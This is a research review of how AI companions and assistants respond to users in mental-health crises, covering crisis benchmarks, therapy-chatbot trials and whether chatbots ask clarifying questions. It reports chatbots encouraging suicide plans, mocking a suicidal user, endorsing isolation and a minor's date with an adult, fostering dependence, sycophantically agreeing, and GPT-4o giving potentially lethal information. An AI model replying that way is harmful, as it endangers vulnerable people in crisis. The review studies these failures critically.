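Ren and Ebrahimi (2026) found in *AICompanionBench* that model judges catch explicit harm in real Replika conversations better than implicit harm. A judge made by OpenAI might also favour OpenAI's own assistant, although here Claude scored slightly better than GPT-5.5. Such errors are unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between 77% and 17%, but they make the order of chatbots with similar scores uncertain.

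### Why the ranking is not simply companions below assistants

Grok is the exception. It is a general assistant and the team gave it no character to play, but it had about as many harmful flags as Replika, so selling a chatbot as an assistant evidently doesn't make it safe in a crisis.

However, Grok's flags were mostly of a different kind. With a user who had a plan, about two-thirds of them were for claiming to replace professional care or for putting itself above other people. Grok received 1.3 flags per conversation for romanticising suicide, encouraging the plan or giving practical help with it, compared with 3.7 to 6.2 for the companions. The headline measure doesn't show this difference because it counts any five harmful flags alike. In one conversation, Grok told the widow that it wouldn't send her to a doctor and that she could come back at three in the morning. This fits the test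 by Singh and colleagues, in which an older version of Grok encouraged attachment more than any other model.

The "Therapist" character had the worst score. In one conversation it mocked a father who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts, bringing up his drinking and his wife's disappointment. Naming the character "Therapist" set the model's role but gave it no clinical skill. The name may also do harm, since people lower their guard with a therapist and give more weight to what the therapist says.

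The three Character.AI characters had similar scores despite very different descriptions. This suggests that the platform's shared model and settings determined most of the overall risk, although the scores were too close to the maximum to show much difference. The descriptions did affect the kind of harm. The bully shamed users who had no plan an average of 4.6 times per conversation, while the best friend almost never did.

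Recognising the risk didn't ensure a safe reply. Grok fully recognised it in 85.0% of its conversations but still received five or more harmful flags in 82.5%. Among the assistants, the correlation between recognition and harmful replies was −0.165, which means recognition accounts for less than 3% of the variation in harm (0.165 squared is 0.027). With 480 conversations, even a link this weak is statistically significant. Liao, Lim and colleagues call the association weak in their results section, but their conclusion overstates the contrast between the two kinds of product. There they write that recognition and safer replies "moved together" in the assistants, while recognition made no difference in the companions.

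The correlation may understate how much recognition matters, because the assistants fully recognised the risk in 92.7% of conversations, which left few failures for comparison. The paper gives no correlation for the companions, so readers can't check the claim about them.

The scoring rules probably explain part of the drop in recognition at the planning stage. Full recognition fell from 62–88% of conversations to 17–28% for the Character.AI characters, and from 100% to 76.7% for Claude. A chatbot that misses even one message about a plan can't get full recognition for that conversation, and this rule matters mostly when the user has a plan.

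### The model underneath

Liao, Lim and colleagues write that their MIRROR-Eval data don't show whether the companions did so badly because of training, system prompts, product design or something else. Outsiders can only test a deployed product as a whole.

*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) isolates one of these causes, the underlying language model, by testing models rather than products. It gave ten models the same kind of companion role, with a name, a personality and a relationship suited to each simulated user. A second model played the user and pushed towards a particular kind of harm. The share of conversations that turned unsafe, averaged over different conversation lengths, ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 43.2% for Qwen3-32B. All ten models had the same kind of role, so the choice of model makes a very large difference. A company could probably make its companion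 much safer by running it on another model, without changing the character.

These percentages aren't comparable with those from MIRROR-Eval, because many of the harms in *CompanionSafe*, such as controlling behaviour and infidelity within the pretend relationship, have nothing to do with a crisis. But the average rate did rise with conversation length, from 9.8% in conversations with a single reply to 28.1% in those with seven. Only about one in six of the seven-reply conversations that went wrong did so at the first reply.

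To measure the effect of the role itself, a researcher would have to run the same model with and without the character, changing nothing else. Only Replika's makers can easily do that with Replika.

### When the danger is not spelled out

Many people in danger never use the word suicide, and some want to do other harmful things. Clark (2025), in *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, posed as three troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to approve two bad ideas from each teenager. He asked any chatbot that wasn't already a therapist to act as one. He praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them until they took a clear position.

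All ten chatbots opposed a manic boy's wish to try cocaine, and nine opposed taking a knife to school. But nine supported a depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month and talk to no humans. Three supported her wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without noticing that she meant suicide. Three also approved of a 14-year-old's date with a 24-year-old teacher.

The chatbots supported about a third of the 60 proposals (19 according to the article's text, but 20 when either of its tables is added up). ChatGPT and Gemini each supported one proposal out of six, Replika supported three, and the companion Nomi supported five. On Character.AI, one therapist character supported one proposal and another supported three. The apps sold for therapy did no better than ChatGPT. Two supported one proposal each, and Earkick Panda supported three.

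Clark had only one conversation per scenario with each chatbot and knew which one he was talking to, so a difference of one or two ideas between products may be chance. Nine of the ten chatbots agreed to a user's plan to isolate herself for a month, which is harder to dismiss. They called the plan "mature" and "bold", and some offered to write to her parents to defend it.

*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* found the same weakness in Replika. In the study, Juneja and Lomidze had a language model play nine personas with conditions such as depression, anxiety or an eating disorder. A second model classed 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful. It classed none of the replies as harmful when the depressed personas had active suicidal thoughts, but 46.9% when they wanted to withdraw from other people, and 62.5% in two of the eating-disorder scenarios.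 Each scenario's rate seems to be based on only about 32 replies, but the differences are large.

Replika's harmful replies came mostly from its tendency to agree with users. It affirmed or echoed the user in 90.9% of its replies. This did no harm in the four anxiety scenarios, where reassurance was usually fine. But when a persona felt guilty about eating and planned to skip food the next day, the same tendency led Replika to promise its support. Character.AI did worse in a repeat of the test, with 35.7% of 1,586 replies harmful, again mostly because the characters agreed with the user.

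Replika gave no harmful replies about active suicidal thoughts in this study, yet averaged 18 harmful flags per conversation about a suicide plan in MIRROR-Eval. Differences between the studies may explain the gap. They used different rubrics and tested different versions of the app several months apart, and Juneja and Lomidze set their paid accounts to romantic mode. Phrasing may also matter. The chatbots Clark tested reacted at once to explicit talk of suicide but missed the euphemism, and the widow in MIRROR-Eval spoke about rest and going home. If safeguards respond mainly to explicit words, a company that tests only with explicit words will overestimate its product's safety.

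### Conversations with real users

All the tests so far used invented users whom researchers had designed to be difficult. In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied about 47,000 turns of conversation with real people. Replika and Character.AI users donated some of the conversations, and the rest came from an experiment in which 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions.

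The team used a language model to sort each user message into one of five types, such as distress about an outside event, distress from within, or a request for help, and each reply into one of seven, including advice, caring, follow-up questions and agreement. They then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that best explain a series of choices. On conversations not used to fit the model, this technique predicted replies about as well overall as simple counts did, so the main results don't depend much on it.

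When users expressed distress without directly asking for help, GPT-4.1 gave practical advice more often than Character.AI (by 25 percentage points) and Replika (by 30). Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. Character.AI had no typical response, probably because its figures combine many different characters. When users asked for help directly, the three didn't differ reliably, and all of them mostly gave practical support.

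This study describes how chatbots tend to respond, but doesn't measure whether users were better off. Replika's questions could show real attention to the problem or, as Juneja and Lomidze suspect, just keep people talking. The comparison between products is also weak, because donated chats and a paid-for experiment attract different people, and the donors chose what to share. Nearly all of the Replika text comes from a few very long conversations.

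The evidence for change over time is stronger, since it concerns one chatbot and one group of people. The chance that GPT-4.1 asked a follow-up question in response to distress from within fell by about eight percentage points a week, while it became more likely to set boundaries or refer people elsewhere. Chu and colleagues interpret this as gradual disengagement. They may be right, but a chatbot that has a record of three earlier sessions also has less to ask about.

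### Tools built for support

A test from August 2025 suggests that many purpose-built tools were not ready for users in crisis, even though they should have the advantage there. In *Performance of mental health chatbot agents in detecting and managing suicidal ideation*, Pichowicz, Kotas and Piotrowski gave 29 chatbots the same series of messages, based on a standard clinical scale, that showed steadily rising suicidal risk. None met the initial criteria for an adequate reply. Fifteen met a looser standard that the team called marginal, and the other fourteen were inadequate.

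The most common error was a wrong emergency number. Pichowicz told Science in Poland that many apps gave American numbers to users who hadn't said where they were. Even when users named their country, only slightly more than half of the chatbots gave the right local number. A developer can fix that with a list of numbers, but the other common failure, missing the context of what the user had said, is harder to fix. The test used scripted messages and a demanding pass mark, so its results can't be compared with the 83.3% that assistants achieved with Brewster's paediatricians.

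The evidence that such tools reduce symptoms is better. The most important trial of a tool that writes its own replies is *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025), which tested Therabot on 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers recruited them through social media advertisements, then gave some Therabot and put the others on a waiting list. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) reported that Therabot reduced symptoms of all three conditions more than waiting did. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for eating disorder concerns.

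Because the researchers assigned people at random, the extra improvement is very probably due to Therabot. But the percentages measure how far users' symptoms fell, and people on a waiting list often improve a little too, so Therabot's effect is probably smaller than those figures. Comparing Therabot with a waiting list also can't show whether its therapeutic design mattered or whether regular conversation with any decent chatbot would have worked. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* notes that the people in the eating-disorder group did not yet have a diagnosed disorder.

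Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller trial, reported in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, that assigned 147 adults to ChatMind (a purpose-built therapy app), ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot. After three weeks, both chatbots had lowered scores on a common depression questionnaire by almost the same moderate amount compared with no chatbot (effect sizes of 0.47 and 0.44). Neither had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale. In the ChatGPT group, 62% of people completed all their sessions, compared with 39% in the ChatMind group.

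Kuta and colleagues designed the trial as a pilot, large enough to detect only very big effects, so it doesn't prove that ChatGPT is as good as a therapy app. It does mean that a company can't assume a therapeutic design gives its product an advantage. The trial ended in early 2025, so both groups used models that are now old.

Older chatbots that deliver cognitive behavioral therapy have been studied for longer. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, a review of 14 studies, found consistent short-term reductions in depression and mixed results for anxiety. In the first of these trials, students who used Woebot for two weeks improved more than students who received only information, with an effect size of about 0.44.

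None of this shows that the tools are safe in a crisis. Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and Dartmouth reports that the Therabot team warned that chatbots like theirs can be dangerous to people in crisis unless clinicians oversee them. A tool could easily lower its users' average depression score and still fail a user who has a suicide plan.

### Whether companions help anyone

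Companions seem to help some people. *The Digital Mirror*, a 2026 review, lists Replika with Woebot, Wysa and others among systems that appear to reduce anxiety and depression in the short term. This is weak evidence for companions in particular, because the list also includes tools built for therapy. Deng and colleagues found that mood improved with mentors and supportive friends, which also suggests a benefit, but a better mood during a chat may not last.

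In MIRROR-Eval, the companions listened without judgement almost seven times per conversation with users who had no plan, about 60% of the assistants' rate, but they also made many mistakes in those conversations. A lonely person who never reaches a crisis might get mostly the listening, which could be why so many users speak well of products that fail badly in crisis tests.

The benefits and the failures can both be real, because researchers deliberately test the worst moments and don't measure how often they occur. To weigh the benefits against the harms, a regulator would need measurements of both for the same product. A trial that randomly gave people a companion chatbot or nothing could measure the everyday benefit, but unless it were enormous, it would include too few crises to measure the harm.

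## Asking before giving advice

Someone who writes "I can't do this anymore" may be talking about a job, a marriage, a degree or staying alive. A friend would ask which one they meant. A chatbot can ask too, but it can also assume the most likely meaning and start giving advice, and its reply will sound just as confident if the assumption is wrong.

A clarifying question checks what the user meant ("Do you mean the job?"). A follow-up question asks for more about something already understood ("How long has it been like this?"). In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) pass on a way to tell them apart. If a question sounds awkward with "OK" in front of it, it is probably a clarifying question.

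### What goes wrong without questions

Suppose a user writes, "My mum and I fight every night. How do I make it stop?" A reply that recommends calmly setting boundaries assumes that the fights are only verbal, that the mother is sober and well, that the user could leave the house if they needed to, that they want to go on living there, and that they want advice more than comfort. If each assumption has a 90% chance of being right and they are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Such assumptions tend to be correlated, since a mother who drinks may also be more likely to hit, so the true figure would probably be between 59% and 90%. Even so, a chatbot that sounds certain would often give advice that doesn't fit the user's problem.

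People also leave out information because they don't know it matters. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which language models assessed medical scenarios accurately when researchers supplied all the details. When members of the public acted out the same scenarios with the same models, performance fell by more than half.

If a chatbot gives advice before asking questions and guesses wrong, the user can correct it, but one correction often isn't enough. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled messages in real chat logs. A user's message had a 12% chance of being an attempt to fix a misunderstanding, and a 30% chance if the user's previous message was one too. The first misunderstanding needn't have caused the next, since some requests are hard to explain. Still, a tired and upset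 person may give up before the chatbot gets it right, or may not notice the guess because nothing in the reply marks it as one. A guess that the product saves as a fact about the user can also distort later conversations.

Instead of asking questions, assistants in the same logs gave more than the user had reasonably requested in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant in a separate dataset. A long reply that covers several possibilities reduces the risk of misunderstanding, but it leaves the user to work out which suggestion fits, which is hard for someone who is crying.

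### How older models compared with people

In a 2023 paper, Shaikh and colleagues took 100 emotional support conversations between online workers, some of whom had completed a tutorial on giving support. For each message the supporter had written, the team gave GPT-3.5 the conversation up to that point and had it write a replacement. GPT-4 then classified the messages. GPT-3.5 asked no clarifying questions, while the human supporters asked them in about 3% of their messages. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions in 10.8% of its messages, compared with 27.9% for the humans.

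The difference in follow-up questions matters more in practice, because clarifying questions are rare even among people. The paper's main comparison of the 2025 logs found language models three times less likely than humans to clarify, but it compared assistants (2% of turns) with users (6%). In the dataset where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of turns. Those conversations were about practical tasks, so they don't show how often a good listener should check what someone means.

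Therapists tend to ask more questions than chatbots and give less advice. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues had 17 licensed therapists type replies to two fictional users, one with a relationship problem and one with depression who went on to mention suicidal thoughts. They sent the same messages to popular chatbots in May 2024. On average, therapists asked for elaboration 6.6 times and made 3.0 suggestions, while chatbots asked 3.4 times and made 7.4 suggestions. Chatbots wrote about 1,415 words to the therapists' 393, so therapists asked for elaboration about once every 60 words and chatbots about once every 416.

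The fictional users' messages followed a fixed script, so nobody's questions were answered. A therapist who would normally ask twice and then advise might have kept asking, which would exaggerate the gap between therapists and chatbots. However, the therapists also read some of the chatbots' conversations without knowing which product had written them, and one of their main criticisms was that the chatbots asked too little.

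### What 2026 models do

Newer models ask questions more often, but how often varies greatly by model. For *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* (2026), Notsu, Ryan and colleagues sent 54 messages about everyday emotional difficulties to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2026. Two coders with clinical training categorized the contents of the 162 replies without knowing which model wrote each one. Only 35.2% of the replies contained a question or an invitation to reflect, while 84.6% suggested a way to handle the emotion and 67.3% explained what the user was feeling or why.

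About two-thirds of Claude's replies invited the user to say or think more, compared with fewer than a tenth of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. By subtraction, the figure for GPT-5.5 must be about 30%. Gemini was the oldest of the three models, which may partly explain its low score. The study covered only first replies to messages that language models had written, and a chatbot that advises first might still ask questions later. But the first reply often sets the direction of the conversation, and 32.1% of these replies named an emotion that the user had not mentioned. Notsu and colleagues cite research suggesting that people rate such replies highly and become more certain of the interpretation they were given, so users may well come to believe a wrong guess about their feelings.

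Clinicians made a similar complaint in *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (2026), which examined how models respond when trust between a client and a helper breaks down. The clinicians found that replies usually included the right elements, such as validation and next steps, but moved to solutions too quickly and often assumed what the client felt instead of asking.

Most of the evidence suggests that models can tell when information is missing, even when they don't ask for it. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can classify a question as ambiguous and still answer it without asking what the person meant. Claude models asked most often in that study too, but every model asked less often once the researchers added background passages to the question.

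The most careful test of this skill, in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is a set of puzzles in which the model has to find a hidden answer and can request one missing fact per turn. In one example, the model knows only that an animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Asking whether it has gills identifies the shark if the answer is yes, but leaves three animals if the answer is no. Because the rules are explicit, the researchers can check whether the model had enough information when it answered or just made a lucky guess.

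In the logic puzzles, models judged fewer than 1% of incomplete problems to be complete. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated how many were missing about four times as often as they overestimated it. When models were asked to name the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, none was right on more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only a little, and during the puzzles they often stopped asking questions too soon.

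For 12 of 14 models, conversations succeeded nearly as often when the second question, rather than the first, uncovered a needed fact. But the order of questions did matter in problems based on clinical guidelines, where one finding determines what to check next. A chatbot makes the same kind of ordering error if it asks about a user's sleep habits before learning that their partner has just died.

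These puzzles differ from emotional support because a grieving person's situation can't be reduced to a finite list of missing facts. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which stronger models have since overtaken. The finding that a chatbot can ask one sensible question and still give advice too early probably carries over.

Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Asking*, found one reason models stop asking questions too early. They gave models pairs of cases and asked in which one the known facts already settled the result of a medical score. On one score for stroke risk, for example, two or more points mean high risk. A patient of 80 with heart failure already has two points, so no other fact can change that result. Another patient has high blood pressure but neither heart failure nor diabetes, and their age and stroke history are unrecorded. More is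 known about this patient, but their score could still be anything from one to four.

Models more often picked the unsettled case as settled when the researchers added a relevant fact that still left it unsettled. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3% even with reasoning set to high. GPT-5.5's rose from 34.2% to 52.5% without reasoning, but only from 1.7% to 5.0% with maximum reasoning, and that smaller increase could be due to chance. Irrelevant text did not have this effect, so the models were responding to the amount of relevant information, whether or not it was enough to settle the case.

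If the same bias operates in support conversations, it would affect people who write long messages. Someone who writes six paragraphs about a divorce gives many relevant facts but may not mention whether they are safe tonight. None of these studies tested this, but researchers could easily do so by adding detail to a distressed message while still leaving out whether the writer is safe.

### Why models answer first

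After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it on example requests paired with replies that carry them out, such as a request for a cover letter followed by the letter. Most users want their requests carried out most of the time, but this training also teaches the model to treat a sad message as a request for a solution.

Preference training, in which raters choose between pairs of replies, can also discourage chatbots from asking questions. Raters usually compare single replies, but a question becomes useful only after someone answers it. In one widely used set of such pairs, Shaikh and colleagues found a question in 13.77% of the preferred replies and 18.35% of the rejected ones. The preferences in that set were AI-generated, so human raters might differ.

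*Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025) shows how misleading single replies can be. In the study, 150 members of the public and 23 therapists rated written answers to real mental health questions. Both groups rated the chatbots' answers above answers written by therapists on clarity, respect and support, yet 74% of participants said they would rather go to a human therapist. Participants also had to rate the statement "This response answers the question", on which a therapist who replied with a good question would score badly.

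The 2023 paper goes further and concludes that preference training makes models use fewer "grounding acts", its term for follow-up questions, clarifying questions and short acknowledgments such as "I see". But its own figures support only part of this. The team compared models before and after two common methods of preference training, DPO and PPO. These are the shares of messages containing each act:

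| | Mistral before | Mistral after DPO | Llama before | Llama after DPO | Llama after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 20.0% | 16.0% | 15.2% | 11.2% | 12.1% |
| Acknowledgment | 12.1% | 19.1% | 16.7% | 16.1% | 14.1% |
| Clarifying question | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 2.6% |

Follow-up questions became rarer in all three comparisons. Acknowledgments became much more common in Mistral, enough to raise the total for all three acts from 32.6% to 36.0%. Clarifying questions rose slightly in two cases and fell slightly in one, but the numbers are too small for these changes to mean much.

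Preference training had a more consistent effect on timing. The team measured whether models used these acts at the same points in a conversation as humans did, and this agreement fell after preference training for every act in every comparison. For Mistral, they had started from the version that agreed best with humans, so some decline was likely anyway. The evidence suggests that preference training reduced follow-up questions and worsened the timing of these acts, but not that it reduced clarifying questions. The models were small and from 2023, and the large differences between current models suggest that developers can train for either behaviour.

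### When a question is worth asking

Decision theory has a standard way to decide whether to gather more information before acting, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work from 1956 and 1966. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn it into a procedure that a language model can follow:

1. List the situations the user might be in and give each a probability.
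2. Find the reply with the best expected result, given those probabilities.
3. For each question the chatbot could ask, imagine the likely answers. For each answer, revise the probabilities and find the best reply again.
4. Average those results, giving more weight to likelier answers. The improvement over replying now is the value of the question.
5. If the most valuable question is worth more than it costs the user in time and effort, ask it and start again with the answer. Otherwise, reply.

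In symbols, the value of a question *q* is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_{y} p(y \mid q)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where $b$ stands for the current probabilities, $b_y$ for the revised ones after answer $y$, and $V$ for the expected result of the best reply. If every possible answer would lead to the same reply, the question is worth nothing. When someone's cat has died and they want to talk about it, the cat's exact age doesn't matter.

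An example with invented numbers shows why the stakes matter so much. Suppose a missed crisis does 100 units of harm and asking a question does the user 1 unit of harm. Suppose also that the question reveals a crisis, if there is one, 80% of the time, and that the chatbot then prevents all the harm from that crisis. If the chance of a crisis is $p$, asking prevents $0.8 \times 100 \times p = 80p$ units of harm on average, so it is worthwhile when $80p$ is more than 1, or when $p$ exceeds 1/80 (1.25%).

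| Chance of a crisis | Expected cost of not asking | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 1.25% | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5% | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | 20 | 5 |

A chatbot can therefore be 95% sure that a remark is harmless and still have good reason to ask. The procedure also gives it a reason to stop asking. If the chance that the remark isn't harmless was 5%, an answer that reveals nothing lowers it to about 1%, which is below the threshold. If the chance was 20%, the same answer lowers it only to about 5%, so another question seems worthwhile. But someone who hid the truth once may do so again, so rewording the question may achieve little.

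If a chatbot that learns of a crisis can prevent only half the harm, the threshold doubles from 1.25% to 2.5%. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent, so under these numbers it wouldn't make sense to ask everyone about suicide. Something in the message would have to make a crisis roughly eight times as likely to reach even the 1.25% threshold. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI counted people over a week and not individual messages, but it explains why a direct question about suicide suits "everyone would be better off without me" and not a request for a recipe.

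Dong and colleagues tested their procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking a question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that uses the same rule and asks a question only when the expected benefit is greater than that of acting immediately.

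The weak point is that the model has to supply the probabilities. Huang's puzzles suggest that it will often underestimate how much information it is missing, in which case it would undervalue its questions and ask too few. The tests also had a clear measure of success, such as the right disease or the right flight. There is no such measure for a reply to someone whose marriage is ending, and people would disagree about the downsides.

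It is still a useful way to think about design, and conversation makes the choice easier than the formula suggests because a chatbot can reply and ask a question in the same message. "That sounds exhausting" fits almost any reading of the message about the mother, so the chatbot can say it immediately, ask one question, such as whether the fights ever get physical, and hold its advice until the person answers.

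### Too many questions

A chatbot that keeps asking questions can be as frustrating as one that never asks any. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) gave three 2026 models the text of recorded therapy sessions and had them write the therapist's next turn. The models sought information in 64.4% of their turns, and the real therapists in 27.4%. The models often stayed on a subject after the client had said enough to move on.

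The instructions probably caused part of this. They limited the model to two sentences and one action per turn, and included the line "a single question with no preamble is a valid turn". Real therapists were speaking aloud and could see the client's face. When the models ran whole sessions with a simulated client and had no human therapist's words to follow, the figure was 46.0%. This result and the 35.2% of first replies that Notsu and colleagues found suggest that instructions can move a model from asking too little to asking too much.

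The therapists reflected back, summarised or validated what the client had said in 56.6% of their turns, compared with 18.2% for the models. A sentence like "You felt trapped, and then you shut down" checks the therapist's understanding, because the client can disagree, but it demands less of the client than a question does. A chatbot could use this kind of sentence when it has a fairly good guess and the stakes are low.

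*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) classifies the needless questions that models ask when users request data and charts. Some models ask users to confirm what is already clear, split one uncertainty into ever finer ones, or reopen a settled point in different words. Others ask irrelevant questions. In a support conversation, a chatbot might make the first mistake by asking a widow whether she means that she misses her husband. Shaikh and colleagues add that asking many questions can lead people to reveal more private information than the help requires.

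### Ways to improve the questions

The simplest remedy is an instruction in the system prompt. In the 2023 paper, telling GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions where appropriate, without overdoing it, raised follow-up questions from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, 1.5 times the human supporters' rate. The timing of follow-up questions also improved. Agreement with the human supporters about when to ask one rose from 12 to 26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, and two human counsellors who each continued the same conversations scored only 36. Shaikh and colleagues' conclusion that prompting barely improved the timing is therefore too harsh on follow-up questions. It holds for clarifying questions, which rose from none to 1.2% of messages, but not where people had asked them.

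Baldo and colleagues tried to get the models to ask fewer questions. Describing ten kinds of therapeutic move in the prompt hardly changed the models' behavior. The team then offered the same moves as tools, and the model had to select one, such as reflecting or teaching a skill, before writing each reply. This cut information-seeking from 64.4% to 44.1% of turns, still well above the therapists' rate. It worked much better for GPT-5.6 Terra than for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Having to choose a move first evidently influences a model more than a list of options in the prompt, but the study measured how closely the models resembled therapists, not the quality of their replies.

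Training can address the cause more directly by letting raters see what a question leads to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), several people each gave the answer they would expect to an ambiguous request. The researchers then simulated each person's response to a clarifying question and the model's subsequent answer. They rated the question above a direct reply if it led more people to the answer they wanted. Ties went to the direct reply, to discourage needless questions.

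This is a sensible correction to judging single replies, but emotional support would need a different training target. "The answer they expected" works for a factual request. But a person who expects a chatbot to confirm that their partner is cheating may be better off without that confirmation, and training toward expected answers would then reward sycophancy.

Even after training, models tend to stop asking questions too early. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), researchers removed details from requests and trained models to recover them by asking a simulated user. When the models had to ask a set number of questions, training raised the score for recovered information by about 50 points. When they could choose the number, they asked too few and missed details. A developer might therefore do better to require one question before advice on certain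 subjects than to leave the decision to ask entirely to the model.

Software can also choose which question to ask. In *MedClarify*, Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026) built a system that lists possible diagnoses with probabilities, drafts several questions and asks the one expected to reduce uncertainty most. They tested it on 469 medical cases with a simulated patient. With nearly all the clinical details hidden, it found the right diagnosis 26.9 percentage points more often than the same model without questions, and 5.7 points more often than the model asking questions without this selection method. Asking questions without the method therefore accounted for about 21 points of the improvement.

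When the researchers hid only the imaging results in one set of cases, the result reversed. Unguided questions added about one point, while chosen questions added nearly 24. Most questions help when almost everything is unknown, but when one important fact is missing, the chatbot has to ask about that fact. Many support conversations are probably missing one important fact after the first few messages.

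MedClarify asked roughly nine questions per case, which may be fine for chest pain but would be far too many for someone who wants comfort. Reducing uncertainty is also not quite the right aim, because a question that separates two harmless explanations may reduce it more than one that rules out an unlikely danger. Dong's procedure avoids this problem by taking the consequences into account.

### Whether people end up better off

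The best evidence from real users comes from Google, where Sayres and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, called Wayfinding AI, to ask for context about health problems. In their main study, 130 people discussed a health question of their own with both Wayfinding AI and the ordinary model, in random order and without knowing which was which. The ordinary model had no extra training or instructions to ask for context. People rated Wayfinding AI as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them, and also as more efficient, although its questions took up time.

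The two also looked different on screen, which may have contributed to the ratings. Wayfinding AI put its questions in one column and its best answer so far in another. This layout is a good idea in itself, because users could see a provisional answer before the questions ended. In earlier interviews, people valued questions even when the answer came several turns later.

These are ratings, not health outcomes, and the study excluded questions about mental health. Accuracy improved in MedClarify and in the training experiments, but the users were simulated. Shaikh, Scholich and Baldo and their colleagues compared chatbots' messages with those of human supporters or therapists, while Notsu and colleagues examined only chatbots' replies. None of these studies followed a distressed person to see whether a question had helped.

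Fairly good evidence shows that asking questions first improves answers to problems with a right answer, and that people with health questions like being asked. It is plausible that asking also helps someone who is lonely or grieving, but this hasn't been tested. A trial could test it by giving two groups the same model, with a rule to ask one question before advising in only one group, and comparing their symptoms and their contact with other people a month later. The trial would also need to record who left at the first question, because the results would otherwise leave out people who wanted a quick answer and didn't get one.

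## Responding when a user may be suicidal

Asking a question matters most when the user may be suicidal, but a good response must do more than ask. Teachers, clergy and others without clinical training can learn how to respond in courses known as gatekeeper training. One of them, Question, Persuade, Refer, is named after its three steps: asking whether the person is thinking of suicide, encouraging them to accept help, and putting them in touch with someone who can give it. Clinicians expect something similar from chatbots. For Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, four licensed clinicians defined a minimally adequate reply to a high-risk disclosure as one that acknowledges the risk, expresses concern, encourages the person to seek help, gives a specific resource and invites them to keep talking.

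### Noticing the sign

Current chatbots rarely miss a plain statement of suicidal thoughts. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations in September 2026. The opening disclosures ranged from a wish never to wake up to a statement of immediate intent. The chatbots gave a referral in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they gave it in the first reply.

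Chatbots find it harder to respond well to indirect signs of a crisis. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages from public datasets, covering suicidal thoughts, self-harm, violent thoughts and three other kinds of crisis. A language model scored the replies from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using a protocol written with help from psychologists and people with experience of mental illness. The models were generally reliable when the crisis was explicit, but all five handled indirect or ambiguous signals poorly, relied on formulaic replies and often missed the user's context. GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave very few harmful replies, while GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and a fast version of Grok 4 gave markedly more.

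None of the five is a current flagship, and each received a single message with no history. Formulaic replies are partly a result of the test, since one ambiguous sentence gives a chatbot little to respond to. But chatbots in real use often have to work from a first message too.

The hardest cases combine two things that would each be unremarkable alone. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which the user mentioned losing a job and then asked for factual information that could also help someone end their life. GPT-4o supplied the information. A filter that looks for alarming words would find none in that message.

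### Asking directly

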